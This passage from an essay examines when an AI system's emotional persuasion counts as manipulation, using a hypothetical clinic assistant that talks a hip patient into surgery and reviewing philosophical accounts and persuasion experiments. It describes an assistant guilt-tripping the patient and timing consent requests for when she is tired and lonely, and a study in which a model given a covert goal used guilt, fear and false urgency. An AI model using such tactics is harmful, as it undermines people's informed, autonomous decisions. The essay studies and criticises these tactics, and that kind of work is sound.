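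The concession does little to weaken the hidden-influence view, under which manipulation depends on whether the person knows what is affecting her, not on whether it is an emotion. It is a bigger problem for the view that manipulation bypasses reason. If some appeals to emotion are part of good reasoning, defenders of that view need a way to distinguish them from the manipulative ones, which, according to the encyclopedia, is close to the question the view was supposed to answer. Robert Noggle proposes asking whether the emotion fits the situation, and Michael Klenk proposes asking whether the persuader cares about giving the person reasons.

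### The verdict on the three versions

Version A is not manipulation on any form of this view, because the assistant is open and accurate. It does personalise the conversation, but it does so to answer the patient's actual worry. The verdict would change if the assistant also stored her answer and later used it, without her knowledge, to pick the moment she was least likely to refuse.

Supporters of this view would judge Version B differently. Susser and colleagues would say that if the patient recognises the remark about her daughter's holidays as a guilt trip, the assistant has not manipulated her, though it may have tried to. They would say it has manipulated her if it slips the remark into a message about parking and transport and her resolve weakens without her knowing why. Her awareness matters less to El-Sayed and colleagues. They put arousing guilt to get agreement in their highest-risk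 group whether or not she notices it, and a system that does this can cause process harm even if everything it says is true.

Version C is the clearest case of manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account, because the assistant deliberately conceals why it is writing, exploits tiredness and loneliness, and targets one person. If it told her that it had waited until she was too tired to argue, it could hardly expect her to sign. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify manipulation, as when someone tricks a kidnapper to free a victim. That exception does not apply here, because the hip operation can wait until morning.

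## The view that the wrong lies in misplaced feelings or in a careless persuader

Suppose the assistant never mentions the daughter's holidays or waits for an evening when the patient is tired. But over several weeks it has learned that she answers questions about stairs or sleep in a word or two and writes whole paragraphs about her grandchildren. So it writes, "You told me you watch from the bench now while they play. The pain in your hip keeps you there." Both sentences are true. They make her sad, and she books the operation.

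Philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence would ask whether the user could tell why the assistant chose this subject. Others would ask whether her sadness fits her situation, or whether the persuader cared about giving her a reason. None of them thinks an appeal to emotion is manipulative in itself.

### Feelings that fit

Fear fits a tornado that is coming towards you, and it doesn't fit a light breeze. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes three ways in which an emotion can fail to fit:

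- *It rests on a false belief.* Othello is jealous, but his wife has been faithful.
- *It is the wrong kind of emotion.* Mary has to cancel a picnic, and her friend Peter has reason to be sad. Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her instead.
- *It draws attention to the wrong thing.* Jill is worried about losing her job. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the lay-offs so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her worry is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

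The hip patient's fear of the anaesthetic is misplaced if it rests on the false belief that people often die of it. Delirium is a real risk, so an assistant that made her somewhat more afraid of it could leave her with a more accurate view of the operation.

### Noggle: moving a feeling away from its ideal

Noggle compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the decision, desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person's lever away from its ideal setting. For emotion, this means trying to make a feeling too strong, too weak or aimed at the wrong thing.

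The same method can therefore be manipulative or harmless, depending on which way it moves the listener's feelings. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener feels as sad as their suffering deserves, uses emotion without manipulating anyone. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling".

The ideal could be objective, or it could be the listener's or the persuader's own. Noggle chooses the persuader's. This makes manipulation parallel to lying, since a person lies by asserting what he believes is false, even if it turns out to be true. It also means persuaders can tell when they are breaking a rule against manipulation.

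On this account, the message about the grandchildren is counsel if it aims to give the patient's loss the weight it deserves, and manipulation if it aims to give it more. We can treat the aim as the clinic's and leave open whether software can have one. The games she misses are relevant to the decision about her hip, unlike Jill's job, which had no bearing on the holidays. But the clinic might believe that she already takes the loss seriously and still have the assistant return to it whenever she asks about delirium. Noggle would then condemn the same true sentences, because the clinic would be using them to distract her from the risk of delirium, which she also needs to consider.

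Noggle has since extended the account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2025 version defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty belief, a faulty emotion or a choice that goes against the chooser's own judgement. He added the last kind to cover pressure such as nagging, where a parent buys a child the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. The account is less convincing when the parent decides that a quiet evening is worth buying the phone for, because then the parent has arguably made no mistake.

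### Barnhill: the target's interests

In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's original account but thinks it covers too much. She compares two fathers. One thinks his daughter should save her money instead of travelling to Brazil. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. The other learns that his daughter has embezzled money. He tells her repeatedly that it was wrong, and she returns it out of guilt. Only the first father manipulates, because he makes his daughter feel guiltier than he thinks she should. Similarly, the smell of fresh cookies is a good reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house.

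Barnhill's main change concerns self-interest. In one of her invented cases, an adviser persuades a president to approve harsh policies by telling him they will get him re-elected. The president becomes more selfish than he should be, and so falls short of an ideal, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has merely given him information and advice. Her definition, which Kuss and Leenes borrow, therefore also requires that the person fall short in a way that is typically against their own interests, or likely to be in the circumstances.

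The condition concerns how a person is influenced, so a good result doesn't excuse the persuader. Barnhill calls it manipulation when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take heart medicine that he needs.

Under this condition, a small change of wording could change the verdict on the grandchildren case. "You miss playing with them" appeals to the patient's enjoyment. Even if the message made her want that enjoyment too much, Barnhill would probably not call it manipulation, because wanting more for oneself usually serves one's interests. "They miss playing with you" may make her feel guilty, and too much guilt tends to make people neglect their interests. If the message made the patient feel guiltier than she should, Barnhill would have grounds to condemn it, even if the operation was good for her.

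### Gorin: manipulating with good reasons

Noggle and Barnhill both look for a fault in the feeling or belief the persuader tries to produce. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation need not involve such a fault. He starts from the philosopher Claudia Mills's observation that manipulators treat reasons as tools and care only whether they work. Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin replies that a good reason is sometimes the most effective tool.

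In one of Gorin's cases, a man plans to tell a woman an enormous lie in two months. He spends that time giving her sensible advice and sound arguments to win her trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything she came to believe was well supported, yet Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her all along. In another case, a politician who cares only about global warming argues persuasively for whatever policies are popular. Once elected, she pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may even have been the right ones.

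If he is correct, the assistant could be manipulating the patient even though its message is true, her sadness fits her situation, and playing with her grandchildren is a good reason to have the operation. That would depend on why the assistant gave that reason. It would be worst if the clinic had been building her trust to mislead her later.

The two cases don't quite prove this, because both persuaders have a plan their listeners would object to. That plan may be enough to explain why the listeners seem wronged. The message about the grandchildren doesn't have to be part of such a plan, although it would be if the clinic mainly wanted to fill its operating list.

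Gorin also objects that Noggle overlooks people who manipulate others for what they sincerely believe is the others' own good. Noggle has a good answer, since his test applies to the feeling, not the action that follows. A doctor who terrifies a patient into a necessary operation is manipulating her if he knows her terror is out of proportion to the danger.

Unlike Noggle in 1996, Gorin doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He describes a doctor who words the statistics to make it easier for a severely depressed patient to choose what her own considered judgement supports. Gorin calls this manipulation but sees nothing wrong with it, because depression has left her less able to respond to reasons and she has good reason to make that choice. The hip patient is frightened but can still weigh reasons, so the clinic could not use this excuse.

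### Klenk: the persuader who does not care about reasons

Klenk builds his definition on this indifference to the quality of reasons. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, argues that a persuader acts manipulatively if and only if two things are true:

1. The persuader uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something.
2. The persuader disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for it.

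The persuader may know that she has good reasons. A parent can be sure that a child needs a coat and still say whatever gets the coat on. The persuader also doesn't have to hide anything. In one of Klenk's examples, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She understands exactly how the targeting works, but the advertisements still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

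In a later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaces the word "careless" with "indifferent", because many manipulators plan with great care. He also replaces the persuader's intention with the function of the influence, so that the account can apply to software. For example, a video site's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching. It offers whatever achieves this, and the aim of showing viewers a reason to watch does not help explain its choices.

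Klenk suggests asking whether the persuader would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. He gives the example of a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show people why a moment of calm is worthwhile, but they are if the designers would have sent them anyway to increase use of the app.

The message about the grandchildren is true and gives the patient a real reason, but on Klenk's account it is still manipulative if the assistant is indifferent to reasons. The assistant is indifferent if it would have sent her a picture of a kitten had its records shown that she agrees most readily after seeing one. It isn't manipulating her if it would have ignored that record and mentioned the grandchildren because she had said how much they matter to her. A developer could test for this by giving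 the assistant simulated patients who respond best to something irrelevant. An assistant rewarded only for signatures would probably fail the test.

The definition is broad enough to include much ordinary commerce, since few sellers care whether their methods reveal a buyer's reasons. Klenk accepts this but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. He suspects that it is often permissible when parents deal with young children. In the later essay, he acknowledges that the account still has to avoid classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

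Klenk's account can therefore identify manipulation, but condemning it requires a further argument. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers two, that manipulation fails to respect a person's autonomy and that it replaces her choice with that of outsiders who probably know less about her life. The second resembles Mill's argument for letting patients judge for themselves, and both apply to a clinic.

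### Choosing which fitting feeling to arouse

In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina (2026) applies Klenk's work to systems that recognise emotions. She discusses the view that emotions help people decide by making their own values stand out. On that view, the patient may learn from her sadness that the games matter more to her than she had admitted.

The same view also explains why the message is troubling. A system that chooses which feeling to arouse also chooses which of the patient's values she has in mind when she decides. She loves her grandchildren, but she also values a clear head and dislikes depending on other people. If the assistant arouses only the feelings that favour surgery, her view of the decision will be lopsided even if each feeling fits. Farina argues that more accurate emotion recognition would make manipulation easier, so technical progress could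 solve the problem of misread feelings but create a worse one.

Noggle's account can handle this, because he counts deliberately leaving out relevant facts as manipulation. But he would have to examine the whole conversation, since every message could be acceptable on its own. An assistant that mentioned both the grandchildren and the risk of delirium in the same conversation would be much easier to defend.

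### Accounts without a sharp boundary

Two books from 2025 cast doubt on whether manipulation can be defined precisely. Cohen, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that calling an influence manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. Several features make this comparison apt, including getting into someone's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and departure from what people would expect in the situation. No set of these features is both necessary and sufficient, so cases lie on a scale with no clear dividing line.

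The message about the grandchildren would fall somewhere in the middle. The assistant keeps track of what moves the patient, which she may not expect from a booking system. But love for one's grandchildren is an odd thing to call a vulnerability, and she may welcome the result. Cohen's account explains why people disagree about the case, but it is less helpful to a developer, who has to decide whether the assistant may send the message.

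Sunstein also doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation. He still proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, for which he thinks an approximate definition is enough. In earlier work that Klenk quotes, he called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By that standard, the message is acceptable if it leads the patient to think about what she wants from the operation, but manipulative if the assistant follows it immediately with the consent form, while she is still upset.

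Klenk objects that people often have good reason to feel or do something without reflecting on it, so an influence that skips reflection need not be manipulative. People do have good reason to jump out of the way of a car without reflecting, but the objection is weak when the decision is about an operation that can wait.

### How much fear is fitting?

Noggle himself raises an objection to any account based on fitting emotions, which is that nobody can say how much fear is the right amount. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or annoyance, hope or worry, and he doubts that an objective standard exists. Two patients could hear the same figures about delirium and one could be terrified while the other was unconcerned, and it is hard to see which of them would be mistaken.

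This is partly why Noggle uses the persuader's own standard. Applying it requires knowing only how afraid the persuader thinks the patient should be, not how afraid she actually should be. But by this standard, someone who sincerely thinks the fear is warranted isn't manipulating anyone by stirring it up. Noggle accepts this conclusion about a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear, and says we should condemn him for his racism instead. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who honestly believed every patient should dread a worn hip could frighten them all without manipulating any of them.

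Barnhill seems to have become less willing to excuse sincere persuaders. In the draft with the two fathers, she uses the persuader's standard. Her published definition, which the encyclopedia quotes, does not say whose standard counts. In the published version of the guilt trip, which Klenk quotes, the father thinks his daughter's extreme guilt is appropriate, but Barnhill still treats the case as manipulation. On that view, a clinic could not defend itself just by being sure that the patient ought to feel guilty.

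The persuader's standard is also hard to apply to software, which may have no view about how sad a grandmother should be. The political theorist Keith Dowding, also discussed in the encyclopedia, sets a stricter condition for persuasion in a democracy: persuaders may not appeal to emotions they do not share. An assistant without feelings could never meet this condition, so even a gentle mention of the grandchildren would be ruled out.

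A second reply is that many cases are clear even if the right amount of fear is uncertain. Fear based on a false belief is unfitting however strong it is, and so is fear about something irrelevant to the decision. Barnhill adds that the uncertainty matches how people argue. Those who call a sad film manipulative usually think it makes viewers sadder than the story deserves, and its defenders disagree. The account may therefore be right to leave such cases open.

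Klenk's account doesn't require a standard for emotions, because it concerns how the persuader chose the method. But it does require a definition of what counts as revealing a reason, which Klenk lists as an open question. If sadness can reveal a reason by showing the patient what she values, someone must still decide when it has begun to exaggerate that reason.

For a medical decision, the patient's own standard may be the best one. Noggle rejects the listener's standard because a persuader may have no idea what it is. But an assistant can ask the patient, "How much does playing with them weigh in this, compared with your worries about the operation?" Her answer would not be perfect, especially if the assistant had just made her sad, but it would give the clinic a standard other than its own opinion.

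### The verdicts on A, B and C

Version A would not normally count as manipulation on any of these accounts. The assistant reduces a fear that was out of proportion and mentions the risk of delirium, which deserves some fear. It also passes Klenk's test, since a system aimed only at getting her signature would have little reason to volunteer a warning that might put her off. But if the assistant gave the warning only because frankness makes patients more likely to sign, Klenk would call that manipulative, and Gorin's argument supports the same conclusion.

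Noggle, Barnhill and Klenk would judge Version B differently. For Noggle, the clinic is manipulating the patient if it thinks she has no reason to feel so guilty about her daughter's holidays. If the clinic sincerely thinks she should feel that guilty, he has to say that it isn't manipulating her and find some other fault, such as cruelty. Barnhill's published discussion of the guilt trip supports a firmer condemnation, because exaggerated guilt tends to make people neglect their own interests. Klenk would condemn the assistant if it used guilt because guilt works and would have done so even if the guilt revealed no reason to the patient.

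Version C is the hardest for Noggle's original account, since the friendly line arouses no misplaced emotion and the assistant did not cause the patient's tiredness or loneliness. He could say that the assistant tempts her to sign when she thinks she should wait, which would be a fault of desire. His 2025 account makes this easier to say, because it counts acting against one's own judgement as a mistake. But if she is too tired to have a view about waiting, it is less clear what mistake she has made. Klenk's account does not have this difficulty. The assistant chose the evening because she would be less likely to resist, and the time of day gives her no reason to have the operation.

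## Whether emotional persuasion works better than facts

Version B relies on guilt and version C on timing. Philosophers can condemn both without knowing whether either would get more signatures than an honest account of the risks, but the answer matters to a clinic tempted to use them and to anyone deciding how much to worry about emotional AI. Researchers have now tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, mostly in conversations about politics. Hardly any of the conversations concerned a decision as personal as surgery.

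### Two expectations

Many commentators expect emotional tailoring to make AI exceptionally persuasive. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, warns of a sales pitch that plays to a person's fears and vanities while sounding like a trusted friend. In 2024, New Atlas predicted that a model already good at tailoring arguments to basic personal details would become far more persuasive once it could follow people's emotions in real time. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, said that AI was as good as a person at manipulating someone, and better if both could see the target's Facebook page.

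Others think that AI persuades mainly through information. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can change people's minds, but attributes this largely to the facts they supply and thinks that personalising the argument adds little. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Attention is less of a problem for a clinic than for an election campaign, because the clinic's patients already write to its assistant and read the replies.

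The disagreement is partly about how much people differ in which messages persuade them. If the same message worked best on nearly everyone, a persuader would gain little from tailoring it to each person. In the earlier calculation, the best reply depended on whether the patient was frightened or distrustful, but the numbers were invented, so they aren't evidence that real patients differ this way.

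### Eight strategies and 77,000 people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest test of these ideas. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect of a conversation is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

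The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions for each conversation. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to recast the position in terms of the listener's moral values (moral reframing), or to try deep canvassing, in which two people exchange experiences without judging each other. Another was to concentrate on facts and evidence.

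Instructing the model to use facts worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points from a basic instruction to be persuasive. The next best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5 points, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and trained others on ratings and reasons like these along with details such as age, gender and party.

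The 0.43 points measure only the gain from giving a model personal details about someone it is already talking to. Those details did not include how people felt as the conversation went on, and models without them could still read and respond to everything the participant wrote. A model may learn most of what it needs from the conversation alone.

Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Emotional tailoring might account for some of that gain, but so might the extra time and facts.

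One part of the study came closer to live adaptation. At each turn, the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect by 2.3 points for open models and 0.6 for leading commercial ones. In the open models, where the method helped most, it reliably increased the number of factual claims, even though the second model could have favoured replies that soothed people or made them feel guilty. This supports the view that facts persuade better than emotional appeals, but all the drafts followed the same strategy, so the second model could not switch from facts to stories when someone stopped listening.

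When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the most persuasive instruction, to concentrate on facts, also made some models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and use weaker ones. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

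### Whether the emotional strategies had a fair test

Hackenburg and colleagues say that their results apply to the strategies as these models carried them out. Stories and deep canvassing may be less persuasive when people know an AI is using them, because people may see the AI as less empathetic. Deep canvassing can work well between humans. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes doorstep conversations that durably changed attitudes to transgender rights and immigration.

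Deep canvassing can also have some effect when an AI does it. In *Deep canvassing using AI*, 1,111 American adults talked with an AI about either immigration or a neutral topic. The deep canvassing conversation reduced prejudice against immigrants by 0.13 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15. Both effects are small, and the study did not test whether a factual conversation about immigration would have done better.

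Facts also worked better in a study of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, published in *Nature*. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, researchers looked for 27 strategies in the conversations, and the use of facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive. But Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive* that the models had detailed instructions to argue their case respectfully. A model with those instructions has little reason to attempt a skilful emotional appeal, so the study is weaker evidence about how persuasive such appeals could be.

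### AI against expert persuaders

Until recently, AI did not seem to persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations), though results varied widely across studies. In the material it reviewed, human messages were typically more vivid and emotional, and AI messages more analytical. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of those included used GPT-3, so the average is a poor estimate of how persuasive current models are.

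Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, an AI or a human tried to change people's minds about British policies in a text chat. The researchers gave the best human persuaders cash prizes and time to prepare, and let the debaters choose the topics. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

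| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

Hackenburg and colleagues credit this advantage to how much information the AI gave. Its average reply had 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the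 number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and humans.

People also rated their conversation partner. Slowing the AI down took about 12 points out of 100 off its scores for strength of argument and for how much people had learned. Its scores for how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much.

There is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but feelings may matter too. The limit changed the AI's speed, message length and number of claims at once, and its ratings for making people feel understood fell by about 7 points, which could explain part of the lost persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to think of counter-arguments. Because every AI in the three policy experiments had instructions to provide information, we cannot tell from the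 study how well the same models would have done with an emotional strategy.

The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. However, the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories when facts weren't working.

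Facts also worked on people who disagreed. Among those who opposed the policy at first, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human. This result may not apply to the hip patient, who dreads the anaesthetic but already agrees with most of what her surgeon has told her.

### Where facts and feelings overlap

The fourth experiment shows why it is hard to separate emotional persuasion from factual persuasion. Professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. Telling someone what a pound will buy for a hungry child is both a factual claim and an appeal to pity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. People also rated the AI higher for stirring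 their emotions, although Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this may only reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

In the clinic, too, a fact can arouse emotion. Anyone can check the claim "Your daughter has used six days of her holidays to drive you here", so a researcher counting claims would classify it as information, even though it is the guilt trip from version B. When a study finds that facts persuade, part of the effect may therefore come from the emotion those facts arouse.

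A persuader who makes many claims isn't necessarily persuading rationally, because the listener may be unable to judge them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If the hip patient asked about the anaesthetic and received 37 claims in 15 minutes, she might be persuaded mainly by their number.

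Most of the AI's effect on opinion also wore off. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters less when a patient is persuaded to sign for an operation, because the operation can happen before the effect wears off.

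### Google DeepMind's study of manipulative cues

These experiments compared honest-sounding strategies with one another. In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported what happens when a model is told to manipulate. The nine experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India).

The researchers divided participants into three groups of about equal size. For the first group, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and explicit instructions to pursue it with manipulative cues. For the second, it had the same goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information. The third group had no contact with the model and turned over cards that argued for one side.

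| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Support or oppose a policy | Divide money between a safe and a risky fund | Choose between two food supplements |
| Commitment in principle | Sign a petition | Talk to a financial adviser | Talk to a health adviser |
| Commitment of money | Donate part of a bonus | Invest part of a bonus | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |
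| Where AI did better than the cards | Strengthening beliefs, reversing beliefs, petition | Strengthening beliefs, reversing beliefs, investment | Reversing beliefs, with explicit instructions only |

The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards. AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. With only a covert goal, it strengthened people's preference for a supplement less than the cards did.

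This doesn't show that patients are safe from persuasion. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and worked unusually well, so they were harder to beat. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other subjects, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. A clinic's assistant with access to a patient's records might not have those weaknesses.

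The effects also varied by country. Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the United States to commit to an action on policy or health, although the conversations strengthened their beliefs less. A test in London is therefore weak evidence of how the same assistant would affect patients in Delhi.

For the conversations about public policy, the researchers also measured propensity. Another language model checked each reply for eight manipulative cues:

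- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the covert goal. The lower figure is more worrying for a clinic, because if a manager told an assistant to get more consent forms signed, without mentioning guilt or fear, the assistant might still use some of both.

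Using more cues did not reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, outcomes did not differ significantly between the two AI groups, even though one group saw more than three times as many replies with cues. Explicit instructions helped the model strengthen beliefs about investments and reverse preferences between supplements, but the researchers did not count cues in those conversations.

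### Why the correlations do not show cause

Some cues seemed to backfire. In conversations about public policy, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned others or made people doubt their surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with what people did.

The model chose when to use each cue, and it may have chosen differently for different people, so the results don't establish that guilt repels people or that maligning others works. For example, it might appeal to fear mainly when someone is resisting, and people who resist are less likely to change their minds whatever the message.

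An invented example shows how misleading this can be. A clinic's assistant talks with patients about having an operation, of whom 100 are reluctant and 100 are nearly willing. A frightening message would make any patient 10 percentage points more likely to agree, but the assistant sends it mostly to the reluctant ones.

| Patients | Agree after a frightening message | Agree without one |
|---|---|---|
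| Reluctant | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Nearly willing | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 28 of 100 (28%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Overall, patients who received the frightening message agreed less often than those who did not, although it made each of them more likely to agree. Maligning others could instead look more effective than it is, if the model did it mostly with people who were already half convinced. Longer conversations could also mislead, since they give the model more chances to use a cue and the person more time to change their mind.

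Random assignment avoids these problems, and the researchers did assign the model's instructions at random. But the explicit instructions produced a mixture of cues, so if guilt put people off and maligning others won them over, their effects could have cancelled out. To measure guilt's effect, researchers would have to randomize whether the model uses it and keep the rest of the conversation as similar as possible.

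The direction of the correlation for guilt may still be right, since it fits reactance theory and the 1990 study of a guilt-inducing commercial.

### The evidence for tailoring and tone

The best-known evidence for psychological tailoring is a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the study found that messages generative AI had matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than unmatched messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar findings. In one study, people judged political advertisements more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality. In another, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent in a debate, and significantly more persuasive when it had a few personal details about the person it was debating.

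These results conflict with the 0.43 points in the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, but that study matched messages to people's opinions, demographic details and politics, while Matz and colleagues matched them to psychological traits. Two people of the same age, party and opinion may respond to different messages if one is worried and the other carefree.

The studies also used different measures. In some early studies, people rated how persuasive a message seemed, and Hölbling and colleagues note that these ratings can overestimate real effects. Of the seven studies in their meta-analysis, only the GPT-4 debate study tested personalisation, with about 300 people in each comparison. The *Science* study was large enough to measure an effect of half a point. It is better evidence on the kind of personalisation it tested, but it does not show what a system could do if it could read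 someone's fears accurately.

Tone has also made a difference in experiments. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 Americans to imagine they were about to ignore good advice, for example by ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot then tried to change their minds in one of three styles. The blunt version told them what they should and should not do. The polite version asked whether they had considered something else. In the third, which the researchers call verbal leakage, the chatbot let slip its disapproval and then corrected itself, with an "um" or an "I mean". Participants rated the messages from 1 to 7.

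| | Blunt | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot aroused the least reactance and seemed the most persuasive, as the theory predicts. The one that let its disapproval slip seemed to have more personality, and people found it more surprising and engaging, but they felt about as much pressure from it as from the blunt one. Expressing a personality can therefore hold people's attention without making them more willing to follow advice. However, Cox and colleagues cite a large experiment in which hesitations and filler words made people more likely to comply with a voice assistant, so the effect may depend on whether people hear the hesitation or read it.

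The experiment cannot fully separate tone from information. Some polite messages gave a reason, for example that a lighter meal could be healthier, while the published examples of blunt messages gave only orders. The experiment measured how persuasive the messages seemed, and nobody had to skip a real meal.

Tone and facts may also work together. Stafford notes that politeness and civility were among the strategies the models in the *Nature* study used most, alongside evidence. If most of the facts in such studies come in a courteous tone, the studies cannot show how well facts work without it. The hip patient, who feels rushed, might read three figures about anaesthetics in a message that begins "There's no hurry" but ignore the same figures in one that begins "You need to decide".

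### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests emotional modelling on its own. Such a test would have to compare an assistant that adapts to a person's measured resistance with a fixed message containing the same facts. In the studies above, something else always changed too. Conversations lasted longer than written messages and left room for more facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, it gave shorter replies but also made fewer claims.

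A fair experiment could give every patient the same ten facts about an operation. One group would read them in a fixed message. A second group would talk with an assistant that estimated each patient's resistance after every reply and adjusted the order, tone and timing of the facts. A third group would talk with an assistant that repeated the adjustments it had made for a different patient. If the second group changed their minds more than the third, the assistant's reading of each patient's emotions would explain the difference, because both groups discussed the same facts with an assistant. The researchers should also test how well patients understood the operation, since an assistant could increase agreement while reducing understanding.

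Such an experiment would need people with something at stake. So far, most participants have been paid volunteers who talked with a stranger once about a topic they could forget the next day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages may work differently within an existing relationship, such as between doctor and patient. The DeepMind researchers leave voice, video and highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people to future work. The situation of someone who confides in a companion chatbot every night differs even more from these experiments.

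A small average effect could also conceal a large effect on a few people. If personalisation moved one person in 25 by 10 points and had no effect on the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what the *Science* study found. Version C is designed for that one person. The assistant can wait for an evening when this patient is tired and lonely, so its method doesn't have to work on most patients on most days.

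## Emotional attachment, training for approval and the question of intent

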